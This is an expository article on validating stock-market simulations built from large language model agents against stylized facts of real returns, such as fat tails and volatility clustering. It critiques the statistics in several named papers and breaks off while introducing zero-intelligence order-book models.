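# Validating simulations of language model agents against stylized facts of real markets, economies and societies

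## What are stylized facts, and how are they measured?

A stylized fact is a statistical regularity that holds across many real markets, economies or societies, and that researchers state without exact values. For example, extreme price moves happen far more often than a normal distribution predicts. This is true of wheat, the yen and IBM shares, although the numbers differ and there are exceptions.

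The term "stylized facts" comes from the economics of growth. In *Capital Accumulation and Economic Growth*, Nicholas Kaldor (1961) argued that recorded facts have too many snags and qualifications to be summarized accurately, so theorists should be free to start from broad tendencies and look for a hypothesis that explains them. As Jones and Romer (2010) restate them, Kaldor's tendencies include sustained growth in output per worker and in capital per worker, a stable return on capital, and a stable split of national income between capital and labour. Macroeconomists have since added others, such as the Phillips curve (inflation tends to be higher when unemployment is low), but the list that builders of artificial markets use most comes from finance.

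Researchers now build artificial markets, economies and societies whose members are large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nobody can check such a simulation day by day against history, because history is only one of the paths that the same market could have taken. Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy (2025), in *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*, say this is why stylized facts are useful to modellers: a simulated price series need not rise and fall when the real one did, but it should have the same broad statistical properties. Most of the dispute about these simulations is over how much those shared properties reveal about the agents that produced them.

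### Eleven facts about returns

*Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001) reviews several decades of studies and lists eleven properties that price changes share across many markets. Cont meant them as constraints that any model of returns should satisfy, and remarked that most models of the time did not satisfy all eleven.

However, no single asset provided the evidence for all eleven facts. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they hold in the same set of stocks, using every reported trade in the thirty Dow Jones stocks from October 2018 to March 2019. It compared each measure with results from 100 series of purely random returns and found that eight of the eleven facts held.

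| Fact | What it states | In Dow stocks within the day, by Ratliff-Crain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No autocorrelation in returns | Beyond about 20 minutes, past returns do not predict later ones linearly | Yes |
| Fat tails | Extreme returns are far more common than under a normal distribution | Yes |
| Gain/loss asymmetry | Prices show large falls without equally large rises | No |
| Aggregational Gaussianity | Returns over longer periods look more nearly normal | Yes |
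| Intermittency | Volatility comes in irregular bursts | Yes |
| Volatility clustering | Large changes tend to follow large changes, whatever their direction | Yes |
| Conditional fat tails | Tails stay fat, though less so, after a correction for clustering | Yes |
| Slow decay | The autocorrelation of absolute returns fades roughly as a power of the lag | Yes |
| Leverage effect | Falls in price go with higher volatility afterwards | No |
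| Volume and volatility | Heavy trading goes with large price changes | Per minute yes, per trade no |
| Asymmetry in timescales | Coarse volatility predicts fine volatility better than the reverse | No |

Safari and colleagues used a wider range of data, with monthly prices back to 1871, minute-by-minute futures prices and two cryptocurrencies, and found support for seven stylized facts. Their evidence on the leverage effect was mixed, and cryptocurrency returns showed some autocorrelation, unlike returns in traditional markets.

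A modeller who requires a simulation to reproduce all eleven facts is therefore setting a stricter standard than real stocks meet. The leverage effect is the clearest example. Earlier work reviewed by Ratliff-Crain and colleagues found it stronger in the daily prices of indices than of single stocks, so a minute-by-minute simulation of one stock has not failed if the effect is missing. The link between volume and volatility needs similar care, because the time step of many simulated markets is closer to a single trade than to a minute.

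### The measures

Everything starts from the log return. If $P_t$ is the price at the end of period $t$ (a minute, a day), then

$$r_t = \ln\left(\frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}\right).$$

For small moves this is nearly the percentage change, and log returns have the convenience that they add up across periods.

**Excess kurtosis** is the usual first measure of fat tails:

$$K = \frac{E[(r-\bar r)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3,$$

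where $\bar r$ is the mean return and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The subtraction of 3 sets the normal distribution to zero. Because of the fourth power, a day that is five times as wild as another counts 625 times as much. Cramer and Trimborn (2019), in *Stylized Facts and Agent-Based Modeling*, computed it from about 2,538 daily returns between 2008 and the end of 2017, and got 5.9 for the German DAX index, 11.0 for the Dow Jones and 11.1 for the S&P 500.

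The **tail index** $\mu$ describes how fast the probability of a large move shrinks as the move gets larger:

$$P(|r|>x) \approx C\,x^{-\mu} \quad \text{for large } x.$$

A smaller $\mu$ means a fatter tail. With $\mu=3$, a move twice as large is eight times as rare. Under a normal distribution, a move of eight standard deviations is about fifty billion times as rare as one of four. Cont put the index above 2 and below 5 for most data. The standard way to estimate it is the Hill estimator, which takes the $k$ largest absolute returns and averages how far, in logarithms, they exceed the next one down:

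$$\frac{1}{\hat\mu} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{|r|_{(i)}}{|r|_{(k+1)}}.$$

Cramer and Trimborn used the top 5% of absolute returns and obtained roughly 3.1 for the DAX, 2.8 for the Dow and 2.5 for the S&P 500 over the same ten years.

Volatility clustering needs a measure that ignores direction. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot described the pattern as "large changes tend to be followed by large changes, of either sign", and the **autocorrelation of absolute returns** at lag $\tau$ captures it:

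$$C(\tau) = \mathrm{corr}(|r_t|,\,|r_{t+\tau}|) \approx c\,\tau^{-b}.$$

In the S&P 500 sample, the correlation between returns ten days apart is 0.035. The correlation between absolute returns is 0.33 at ten days and 0.14 at a hundred days, so traders can predict the size of future moves more easily than their direction. Cont gave a range of 0.2 to 0.4 for the decay exponent $b$. Safari and colleagues estimated 0.33 for minute data, 0.38 for monthly data and 0.45 for daily data, which is slightly above Cont's range.

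The same formula, with the absolute value removed from the earlier return only, measures the **leverage effect**, $L(\tau)=\mathrm{corr}(r_t,|r_{t+\tau}|)$, which should be negative at short positive lags. *More stylized facts of financial markets* (2001) describes the effect this way: the volatility of stocks tends to increase when the price drops. The name comes from an old explanation that a fall in the share price leaves a firm with more debt relative to its equity and so makes the shares riskier. The correlation between the amount traded in a period and the absolute return measures the link between volume and volatility.

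Many papers report clustering through a **GARCH model**, a statistical model in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and yesterday's squared return:

$$r_t=\sigma_t\varepsilon_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2=\omega+\alpha r_{t-1}^2+\beta\sigma_{t-1}^2.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with variance one and $\omega$ is a constant. After a shock, the expected gap between the variance and its long-run level is multiplied each period by $\alpha+\beta$, which is called the persistence. With daily data, half the shock is gone after about 34 days if the persistence is 0.98, and after fewer than seven if it is 0.90. Cont (2005), in *Volatility Clustering in Financial Markets*, notes that fits to stocks and indices usually give a persistence very close to 1. He adds that the model's memory fades exponentially while the memory in real volatility fades more like a power law, so a persistence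 near 1 is only a convenient summary.

GARCH also shows that the eleven facts overlap. Even with normally distributed noise, the model's returns have an excess kurtosis of $6\alpha^2/(1-(\alpha+\beta)^2-2\alpha^2)$, which is about 1.4 when $\alpha=0.08$ and $\beta=0.90$. Volatility clustering alone therefore produces some of the fat tail, though much less than the excess kurtosis of 6 to 11 in the real indices. A simulation that reproduces both facts thus provides weaker evidence than one that passes two independent tests.

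### How much data a check needs

If a simulated market ran for 100 trading days with independent, normal returns, its sample excess kurtosis would still vary around zero. The standard error for $n$ returns is about $\sqrt{24/n}$, by a theorem in *Modeling macroeconomic time series via heavy tailed distributions*, which gives 0.49 for $n=100$. Sample autocorrelations would also vary, with 95% falling within $\pm1.96/\sqrt{n}$, or about $\pm0.20$. With 2,500 days, roughly ten years of trading, the standard error drops to 0.10 and the band to $\pm0.04$.

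The autocorrelation of absolute DAX returns is 0.21 at a lag of ten days. If a simulated market had exactly that much clustering and were observed for 100 days, a test would find no significant clustering almost half the time. At a lag of fifty days the DAX figure is 0.09, which a test on 100 observations is unlikely to detect. At a lag of a hundred days, 100 observations contain no pairs to correlate.

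A short run makes one stylized fact hard to find, but it makes another, the absence of autocorrelation in returns, easier to "confirm". If a market's returns had a true autocorrelation of 0.15, which trend-following traders could readily exploit, the estimate would still fall inside the $\pm0.20$ band more often than not.

The $\pm0.04$ band assumes independent returns, but real returns show volatility clustering, which makes sample autocorrelations scatter more widely than the band allows. In the ten-year S&P 500 sample, the autocorrelation of raw returns is 0.061 at twenty days and −0.057 at fifty. Both values are outside the band, but that alone doesn't show that the index is predictable at those lags. Cont warns in a 2005 survey that when tails are fat and memory is long, sample autocorrelations may not converge to the true ones.

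Sample kurtosis is an unreliable measure of heavy tails because it has no true value to converge to when the tail index $\mu$ is near 3. A moment of order $p$ is finite only if $p<\mu$, so such returns have a finite variance but no finite fourth moment. The largest of $n$ returns grows in proportion to $n^{1/\mu}$, and its fourth power to $n^{4/\mu}$. Averaging over $n$ observations divides this by $n$, so the largest return's contribution to kurtosis grows like $n^{4/\mu-1}$, which is $n^{1/3}$ when $\mu=3$. Increasing the sample from 100 to 2,500 observations will therefore roughly triple the sample kurtosis, even if the market has not changed.

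The S&P 500 behaves as this predicts. Cramer and Trimborn report an excess kurtosis of 11.1 for the ten years to 2018, 8.1 for the twenty years to 2018, and 26.8 for the period since 1980, which includes the crash of October 1987. In *Stylized Facts and Simulating Long Range Financial Data* (2016), removing the single largest move from a long S&P 500 series lowered the kurtosis from 21.51 to 15.37. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), one observation accounts for more than 80% of the kurtosis in fifty years of the index. Some assets have a tail index above 4, so their fourth moment does exist. *An Empirical Study of the Behaviour of the Sample Kurtosis* (2018) recommends plotting the sample kurtosis against the number of observations to see whether it keeps climbing.

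Anyone who compares a simulated kurtosis with a real one should use samples of equal length and should not read much into a close match. The tail index is steadier, but estimating it takes many returns because only the largest ones are used. The top 5% of 100 returns is five returns, and with $\mu=3$ the Hill estimate then has a standard error of about 1.3, enough to confuse a very fat tail with a mild one. With 2,500 returns, the standard error is about 0.27. Modellers can pool twenty-five runs of 100 days to study the tails, but they need a single long run to measure the slow decay of volatility.

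Comparing a simulation with real data also requires knowing how much time one simulated step represents, because the statistics vary with the interval. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues found excess kurtosis from 10 to more than 1,000 in one-minute returns, and lower values in hourly returns. In a 2005 survey, Cont raised this problem with the Santa Fe artificial stock market, an influential early simulation. It had so many parameters that nobody could say whether a period was a day or a minute, so it was unclear which data to compare it with.

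### Agent-based models, and what it means to validate one

The Santa Fe market is an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individually specified agents interact to produce aggregate outcomes. Cramer and Trimborn trace modern financial agent-based models to Kim and Markowitz, who built one after the 1987 crash to study whether investors with automatic portfolio insurance had made the market more volatile. Such a model needs a rule for how each agent decides and a mechanism that turns the agents' orders into a price. Often the agents also influence each other in other ways, such as through a tendency to copy.

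In a well-known model by Lux and Marchesi, described in Cont's 2005 survey, traders switch between two strategies. Fundamentalists bet that the price will return to the asset's underlying value, and chartists follow trends. The market is calm most of the time. When the share of chartists passes a threshold, volatility rises sharply, but stabilizing forces soon bring it back down. The switching produces fat tails and volatility clustering, even though the underlying value follows a random walk with normally distributed steps.

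In an LLM agent, a prompt to a large language model replaces the written rule. The model receives, say, recent prices and company news, perhaps with a personality to adopt, and its reply becomes an order. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) identifies variety as the attraction, since prompts can produce traders with many different roles and decision styles. The number of traders also matters. In *Simulation of Stylized Facts in Agent-Based Computational Economic Market Models*, Beikirch, Cramer and colleagues (2019) reran an influential rule-based market with 999 agents instead of 99, and the tails of its return distribution changed drastically. Another model produced the same overall pattern with a hundred agents and with five million. LLM calls cost far more than simple arithmetic, so builders of LLM markets can seldom afford to check whether their results depend on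 the number of agents.

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its output fits data, while validation means testing whether the model represents its target well enough for a stated use. If a modeller increases the noise until the excess kurtosis reaches 8, that value can no longer test the model, so validation needs a regularity that was not used in the tuning. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) cites the economists Fagiolo and Roventini, who argue for this reason that modellers should fix their validation targets before they calibrate.

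Calibration is harder to separate from validation when the agents are LLMs. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) notes that behaviour can depend on prompts, personas, memory and the choice of model. Each of these is in effect a parameter, so a researcher who rewords a prompt until the price chart looks right has calibrated the model, whether or not the paper mentions it. The same work describes a circular problem that predates LLMs. Calibration assumes that the model's structure is sound, but a modeller can judge the structure only at particular parameter settings. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review of the field, found that researchers had not dealt adequately with validation, and argued that the opacity of LLMs may make existing problems worse.

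### Simulating people, simulating AI agents

The most important part of the definition is "well enough for a stated use", because researchers use LLM agents for two quite different purposes.

In a simulation of people, LLM agents stand in for human traders, households or users. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, presents its LLM trader as a more sophisticated representation of human investors, and supports this by showing that the market keeps its key stylized facts when such traders join. In a simulation of AI agents, LLM agents represent AI systems that firms or people might deploy, and the researcher wants to know how the LLM itself behaves.

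*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to repeat a classic laboratory market experiment that the economist Vernon Smith ran with human subjects and described in a 1962 paper. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each know only their own limit price, and theory predicts six trades per round at $2.00. With Smith's subjects, the spread of transaction prices around $2.00 fell from 11.8% in the first round to 3.5% in the fifth. With a small OpenAI model as every trader, the spread fell from 27.6% to 11.7%. With larger models from OpenAI and Google, it went up and down without a sustained fall.

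The agents fail as a simulation of people, so they are unsuitable for studying human markets, but the result is useful to anyone designing markets in which such agents will trade. Struski and colleagues treat it as a finding about AI agents. The result in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) can also be read either as a failed simulation of people or as a finding about AI agents.

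The evidence needed to validate a simulation therefore also depends on whether it simulates people or AI agents. A simulation of people needs human data, preferably on both prices and individual choices, such as how often people in an information cascade drop their own information to follow the crowd. A simulation of AI agents needs the models, instructions, tools and data feeds that firms would really use. It also needs realistic trading rules and a realistic price impact, meaning how far the price moves for a given imbalance between buy and sell orders. Stylized facts can help to check the trading rules and price impact. They are a poor check on the agents, because a market full of AI traders might have different regularities from the markets that Cont surveyed, so a simulation that doesn't match those markets could still be accurate.

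Past automation suggests that the stylized facts depend little on who trades. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues report that the median time between trades in Dow stocks fell from about 23 seconds in the mid-1990s to under a thousandth of a second by 2018. Machines took over much of the trading during that period, yet eight of the eleven facts hold in the later data. These facts are therefore good evidence that a price series looks like a market's, but they don't help much in telling whether people, simple programs or LLMs produced it.

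## Which stylized facts do stock markets of LLM agents reproduce?

If the stylized facts depend so little on who trades, a market of LLM agents should reproduce them too. Most teams that build such markets report that theirs does, but they have checked very different things. One team never tested for fat tails, another shows its facts in plots without giving numbers, and a third counts an autocorrelation of 0.01 as a success.

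In all these markets, the LLM simulates a person, either a retail investor or a fund manager. The markets differ mainly in how much of each trade the LLM decides. In older designs, it chooses the direction, size and price of every order, while in more recent ones fixed rules make most of these choices.

The Agent-based Simulated Financial Market (ASFM) is an early market in which the LLM decides the whole order. In *Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave each agent some cash and one of four investment styles, such as value investor or contrarian, and let it trade shares in invented companies. Each day the agent sees recent prices, the order book and economic news, and places its orders. A matching program pairs the highest bid with the lowest offer and sets the trade price halfway between them, repeating this until the best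 bid is below the best offer. The closing price is the average of the day's trades.

Gao and colleagues measured trading activity and volatility, and checked whether the market reacted to news as economists would expect, but they did not test any of Cont's facts. Share prices rose after a cut in interest rates, and thirty-day returns were relatively high when inflation was 2% to 3%. These reactions are weak evidence, because the LLM's training data may have described markets behaving this way. Volatility depended heavily on the agents' profiles. It fell from 1.45% to 0.37% when every agent had the same simple instruction, and rose to 2.68% when all of them were aggressive investors. Whoever writes the profiles can therefore set the market's volatility, even unintentionally.

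### TwinMarket's investors and their trading day

*TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) went much further in modelling the individual investor. Its 100 participants, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o, trade ten indexes built from the stocks in Shanghai's SSE 50. The simulation covers 15 June to 15 November 2023, about a hundred trading days.

Yang and colleagues based their simulated investors on 639 users of Xueqiu, a Chinese social network for investors. They used 11,965 transactions to compute how strongly each user showed four habits: selling winners too early, buying lottery-like stocks, diversifying too little and trading too often. They then sampled new profiles with the same mix of traits. One simulated investor, a man from Hubei, sells anything that has gained more than 10% and holds on to losing stocks. GPT-4o scored each profile for rationality. The top 40% became fundamental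 investors and the rest technical traders, and the top 10% received ten times as much money as the others.

Each agent's day follows a scheme called belief-desire-intention. The belief is a paragraph in the first person about the economy, valuations, the market trend, other investors' mood and the agent's own skill. The desire is what the agent wants to find out, which becomes a set of search queries over news and company announcements. The intention is what it finally does. On a trading day, the agent

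1. reads posts from other investors and likes, dislikes or reposts them;
2. reads the news, runs its searches and rewrites its belief;
3. picks the indexes it might trade and looks up data on them, up to the previous day;
4. chooses to buy, sell or hold each one, with a size and a price;
5. writes a post of its own.

The social feed depends on who trades alike. If $w(u,i)$ is how much user $u$ has traded in industry $i$, with recent trades counting for more, the similarity of two users is

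$$S(u_1,u_2)=\frac{\sum_i \min\big(w(u_1,i),\,w(u_2,i)\big)}{\sum_i \max\big(w(u_1,i),\,w(u_2,i)\big)}.$$

The similarity score between two users is 1 if they trade identically and 0 if they have no industry in common. An agent sees posts only from users above a similarity threshold, with popular and recent posts first, so it mostly reads investors who already trade as it does. When such agents later act alike, they could be herding, or their behaviour could have been correlated before anyone posted.

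Prices come from a call auction, which collects the day's orders and executes them together to maximize trading volume. As on the real Shanghai exchange, prices can move at most 10% from the previous close, which limits the size of returns whatever the agents do.

Yang and colleagues write that the market reproduces its facts "without relying on any rule-based techniques", which is true of the individual orders. But the designers divided the traders into fundamental and technical types, a split common in rule-based markets such as Lux and Marchesi's, and wrote prompts that lead each type through its analysis step by step.

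### TwinMarket's four facts

Yang and colleagues claim four stylized facts, and present all of them in plots next to historical data, without the underlying statistics.

The first claim is that log returns have a sharp peak and fat tails. The paper gives no kurtosis or tail index, so a reader can't tell whether the tails are as fat as those of a real stock index or only a little fatter than those of a normal distribution.

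The evidence for volatility clustering is a GARCH fit in which $\alpha+\beta$ is "close to 1". This is hard to use without the exact value, because near 1 a small difference in $\alpha+\beta$ changes the half-life of a shock several times over. The sum is also hard to estimate from a short run. If it is 0.98, a run of a hundred days contains only about three half-lives.

The claim is that volume correlates positively with returns, but Cont's stylized fact relates volume to the size of price changes, whatever their direction. Higher volume on days when prices rise is also a known regularity, but a market could show it and still have low volume on days when prices crash.

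The most serious problem is with the leverage effect, which TwinMarket describes as "negative returns show weak autocorrelation, indicating persistence in downturns". This relates falls to later falls, whereas the leverage effect is that falls are followed by higher volatility than rises of the same size. In a GARCH market with symmetric noise, large falls tend to follow large falls because volatility clusters, but they follow large rises just as often, so there is no leverage effect.

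*Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with TwinMarket, uses the usual definition of the leverage effect, a correlation between returns and future variance, and requires that correlation to be below −0.1. TwinMarket's plots don't use this definition, so they are not evidence for or against the standard leverage effect.

### Rumours and a thousand agents

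TwinMarket's best-known experiment tests the effect of misinformation. In the control group, the best-connected users received the day's most important news. In the other group, Yang and colleagues replaced this news with invented rumours that Chinese manufacturing had collapsed, that the shipping company COSCO was about to go bankrupt, and that nobody was buying Moutai liquor. Agents' valuations were 27.5% lower than in the control group, prices fell sharply, and the ratio of selling to buying reached 2.02 times the baseline.

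That last figure comes from a ratio of sales to purchases of 0.495 in the normal market and 0.997 under the rumours. Agents went from buying about twice as often as they sold to buying and selling about equally often. This is a large change, but the paper's phrase "panic-driven selling" suggests more selling than buying.

The experiment shows that GPT-4o investors respond to terrible news by selling. It is weaker evidence of contagion, because an agent that reads about an economic collapse has good reason to sell whether or not its neighbours do. Separating the effect of the news from contagion would require giving agents the same rumours with the social feed switched off.

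Yang and colleagues also ran 1,000 agents and compared the simulated index with the real one over the five months. They report a typical error (RMSE) of 0.02, a correlation of 0.77, no lag and a maximum cross-correlation of 0.9998. But if the best alignment is at zero lag, the maximum cross-correlation should equal the ordinary correlation, 0.77. The calculation probably did not subtract the means. For two series that stay near 1 and typically differ by $d$, the uncentred correlation is about $1-d^2/2$, which is 0.9998 when $d=0.02$, so the reported maximum would add no information beyond the RMSE.

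A correlation of 0.77 between index levels is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two series that drift the same way for five months will correlate strongly even if their daily moves are unrelated. GPT-4o's training data may also include 2023 prices, and other researchers have since re-tested TwinMarket with a simpler trader, so crediting either the fit or the four facts to the LLM's reasoning would require further evidence.

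### FCLAgent: the LLM only chooses to buy or sell

The market in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* has much better statistics, partly because the LLM does so little in it. It has 1,000 traders, and all but a handful follow a standard rule. Each rule-based trader forecasts the return as a weighted average of three terms:

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{w_f+w_c+w_n}\left(\frac{w_f}{\tau_f}\ln\frac{p^f_t}{p_t}+\frac{w_c}{\tau}\ln\frac{p_t}{p_{t-\tau}}+w_n\varepsilon_t\right).$$

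The first term pulls the price $p_t$ back to a fundamental value $p^f_t$, the second continues the recent trend, and the third is noise. The weights differ from trader to trader.

Between zero and five of the 1,000 traders are FCLAgents, which use the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt contains the agent's portfolio and past trades, the current price, the highest and lowest prices so far, and the imbalance of orders in the book. The simulation uses the model's reply only to decide whether the agent buys or sells. The order size is always 100 shares, more than the other traders' orders, so that a few LLM agents can have a visible effect. The limit price is the rule's forecast, minus a small margin if the agent is buying or plus a small margin if it is selling. All orders go into a limit order book, which matches them by price and then by time of arrival.

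The simulation runs for 500 trading days. The paper compares the simulated one-minute returns with those of 18 liquid Japanese stocks and counts a fact as reproduced if its statistic is positive.

| | Kurtosis | Autocorrelation of absolute returns, 1 minute | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | Correlation of volume and absolute return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese stocks | 7.85 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
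| No LLM agents | 5.11 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Five LLM agents | 5.87 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The paper gives every simulated value a check mark, including 0.01. By a stricter standard, only the fat tails are close to the real data. Volatility clustering almost disappears after five minutes in the simulation, while the real stocks still have most of theirs. The link between volume and volatility is about a sixth as strong as in the real data. Adding LLM agents changes these results little, and the market without them already passes every test. The paper claims only that the market still reproduces the stylized facts when LLM agents are added, and its results support that.

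Its main claim is about a different regularity. In real markets, stocks close to their all-time high tend to earn lower returns afterwards. The paper measures this with a regression of the future price ratio on nearness to the high:

$$\frac{p_{t+T}}{p_t}=\text{const}+\beta^h\,\frac{p_t}{\max(p_1,\dots,p_t)}.$$

For the Japanese stocks, $\beta^h$ over ten days is about −0.073, so a stock at its peak earns roughly 0.7 percentage points less over that period than one 10% below its peak. With rule-based traders alone, the coefficient averages −0.001, so the anomaly is absent. With one to five LLM agents, it averages −0.067, −0.042, −0.032, −0.120 and −0.131, respectively.

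All five averages are negative, but each comes from only five runs, and the runs vary a lot. With five LLM agents, the standard deviation across runs is 0.190, which is larger than the effect. No single setting differs from zero at the 5% level. If the 25 runs with LLM agents are independent, pooling them gives an average of −0.078, more than three standard errors below zero, which is decent evidence that the anomaly exists. The evidence that the LLM agents cause it is weaker, since there are only five runs without them and the two groups differ by about 1.9 standard errors. More runs of the rule-based market would take little compute and could settle this.

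The agents' own orders are more convincing. In one run, five LLM agents sold 291 times and bought 102 times when the price was at a new high, although their total purchases and sales were nearly equal. Such selling could hold prices back at peaks. In separate one-off decisions, GPT-4o sold in 97 of 100 trials when it held a gain at a new high, and in 85 when the price had fallen back from a higher peak. Llama also sold less often after a fall from the peak, but Qwen-2.5 7B did not (86 and 87), so the sensitivity to past peaks depends on the LLM.

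The LLM agents kept between 11% and 48% of their wealth in the stock almost all the time, which the paper interprets as a degree of risk management and another sign of realism. This is weak evidence because the prompt includes the sentence "Try to keep your portfolio balanced."

### MarketSim: LLM managers, rule-based traders

*MarketSim* (ICML 2026) makes the fair criticism that agents in ASFM and TwinMarket take turns, while real exchanges match orders continuously, and it tries to fix this. It follows the design of *ABIDES* (2019), an open-source simulator that processes orders one at a time with nanosecond timestamps, as NASDAQ does. LLMs can't respond in nanoseconds, so MarketSim divides each investment firm's work between an LLM and simple programs. The LLM acts as the fund manager, who reads news, policy documents and earnings reports, then sets an indicative price for the stock and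 weights on strategies such as value and momentum trading. The programs act as the firm's traders. Each one draws a strategy at random according to the weights and trades on it at high speed.

These firms trade alongside rule-based retail investors and market makers, for a total of over 15,000 participants. Some retail investors estimate the stock's value by averaging the indicative prices from all the LLM managers and adding noise. The LLMs' opinions therefore affect the price through both the managers' own trades and the trades of these investors, so a mistake shared by all the managers would also affect traders who are nominally independent of them.

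*MarketSim* reports that its simulated market reproduces five stylized facts, in a test it describes as qualitative. It also reports that simulated prices differ from real ones by 3.48% on average. The tests cover stocks from eight sectors and three kinds of news: the US tariff shock of 2025, the debut of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, and corporate earnings announcements. The 3.48% can be compared with the error from forecasting no change. The paper's illustration of the DeepSeek episode covers three trading days on a price axis from $94 to $98, so a constant guess of $96 would never be off by much more than 2%. The tariff shock moved prices far more, so an average error of 3.48% would be harder to achieve there.

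### SUM: one reading of the news for each type of investor

Cao and colleagues give the LLM an even narrower task. They started from two complaints about prompt-based investors. The first is that they use too many tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process). With 500 agents, five stocks and six trading days, their version of TwinMarket used 38 million. The second is that prompts don't reliably set an agent's behaviour. They adapted TwinMarket and StockAgent to a common market. *Shachi* (2025) describes StockAgent as a simulation in which LLM investors borrow, trade two stocks and post on a forum. Cao and colleagues then made the investor profiles more risk-averse in five steps. More cautious investors should place smaller orders, but in five of six combinations of system and investor type, the average order grew at one or more steps. For TwinMarket's value investors, it rose from 0.91%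 of their wealth with the first profile to 3.65% with the third. These tests used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and GPT-4o might follow such profiles better.

In their alternative, the Semantic-Utility Model (SUM), the LLM reads the day's news and forum posts for each stock once for every type of retail investor (value, momentum and noise) and returns a few scores between −1 and 1. Each agent adds its own random error, and a formula turns the result into an expected return $\mu$ and a trade:

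$$z^*=w\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\gamma}\right).$$

Here $z^*$ is the trade as a share of wealth, $w$ is the largest share allowed for that type of investor, and $\gamma$ is the agent's caution. For a value investor $w$ is 0.60. If $\mu$ is 0.05, the least cautious agent ($\gamma=0.04$) trades 51% of its wealth and the most cautious ($\gamma=0.12$) trades 24%. Another rule sets the limit price, with value investors bidding slightly below the previous close and momentum investors slightly above it. So for retail investors, these two rules determine how strongly a piece of news pushes the price. The orders go to a limit order book that follows the rules of the Chinese market. An LLM also runs one institutional investor, through a team of simulated analysts.

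Cao and colleagues provide the most careful list of stylized facts in this literature, with explicit criteria for sixteen statistics, from kurtosis to the leverage effect. They report SUM's values for two of the sixteen, both from a run of 117 trading days in the first half of 2025.

- The correlation between absolute returns on successive days is 0.173, against 0.151 in the real market. This is a close match, but with 117 observations, independent returns would give anything within ±0.18 most of the time. Neither the simulated nor the real market shows significant clustering in this window.
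- The correlation between volume and absolute returns is 0.070, and the criterion is above 0.2. SUM fails, although a sample this short can't rule out a true value of 0.2. FCLAgent's market had almost the same weak link, in a far longer series.

The rest of the evaluation tests how closely the simulated markets track a real index of fifty large Chinese stocks. The correlation of daily returns with the index is 0.264 for SUM, 0.250 for StockAgent, 0.201 for TwinMarket and −0.089 for a market of rule-based traders. In all three LLM markets, however, the institutional investor received the next trading day's news in advance, and real prices entered the simulation every week. Cao and colleagues disclose this but mention neither advantage for the rule-based market. An investor who trades today on tomorrow's news could produce a modest correlation with the index even if none of the LLMs were good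 models of people.

The shape of the return distribution is a fairer comparison, because tomorrow's news helps less in matching it. Cao and colleagues measure how far simulated returns would have to shift on average to match the real distribution. SUM (0.526 percentage points) and the rule-based market (0.534) are practically equal, and both do better than StockAgent (0.573) and TwinMarket (0.594).

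Cao and colleagues also say that they selected these measures and runs after seeing the results. The choice of run matters, since the correlation between SUM's daily returns and the real market's was −0.130 in the run that supplied the two stylized facts and 0.264 in the run used for the comparison. Using more agents does not reliably reduce error. Over six days, the typical error of SUM's index was 2.2% in one run with 500 agents and 3.3% in one run with 1,000.

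### The five markets compared

The stylized facts can be identified in every paper except *MarketSim*. Of the other four, only the FCLAgent paper reports a number for fat tails, and none reports one for the leverage effect in its standard form. The TwinMarket paper supports its four facts only with plots.

| Market | Agents | How orders become prices | Facts tested | Length of series | Baseline |
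|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASFM | LLM investors of four types, number not disclosed | Best bid and offer trade at the midpoint; the close is the day's average | None | 30 days | Economic theory; versions of itself with simpler agents |
| TwinMarket | 100 LLM investors; 1,000 in a second run | Call auction with ±10% limits | Plots only: fat tails, clustering, volume with returns, a non-standard leverage effect | About 100 days | Historical Chinese data |
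| FCLAgent | 1,000 traders, of which 0 to 5 use an LLM | Limit order book | Numbers: kurtosis, clustering, volume with volatility, all-time-high anomaly | 500 days, five runs per setting | 18 Japanese stocks; the same market without LLM agents |
| *MarketSim* | Over 15,000, with LLMs as fund managers only | Continuous order matching, as on NASDAQ | Five facts, judged qualitatively | Three days in the illustrated episode | Real stocks in eight sectors; other simulators |
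| SUM | Up to 1,000 rule-based investors who share LLM readings of the news; one LLM institution | Limit order book | Numbers: clustering at one day, volume with volatility | 117 days | Real Chinese index; StockAgent, TwinMarket and a rule-based market |

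## What does a match show if a simpler model matches too?

The main objection to validating simulations by stylized facts is that different mechanisms can produce the same aggregate pattern, which modellers call equifinality. If traders who place orders at random also produce fat tails, then fat tails in a market of LLM agents are weak evidence that the agents decide as people do. The FCLAgent market, for example, passed every test of the usual facts before any LLM agent joined, and the agents may have added only the all-time-high anomaly.

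### Random traders in an order book

A zero-intelligence trader places random orders within simple limits. Gode and Sunder (1993) introduced the name in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, when they replaced the human traders in a laboratory market with programs that submitted random bids and offers. The programs' only constraint was that they could not sell below their cost or buy above their valuation. With this constraint, the market achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of such an auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. Prices were much more volatile without the constraint, according to *Econophysics* (2009).

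Efficiency depends on whether the right buyers and sellers trade, so this result has no bearing on fat tails. Physicists later built random markets that do have them. In one by Maslov, in *Simple model of a limit order-driven market*, each step works as follows:

1. A new trader arrives, and is a buyer or a seller with equal probability.
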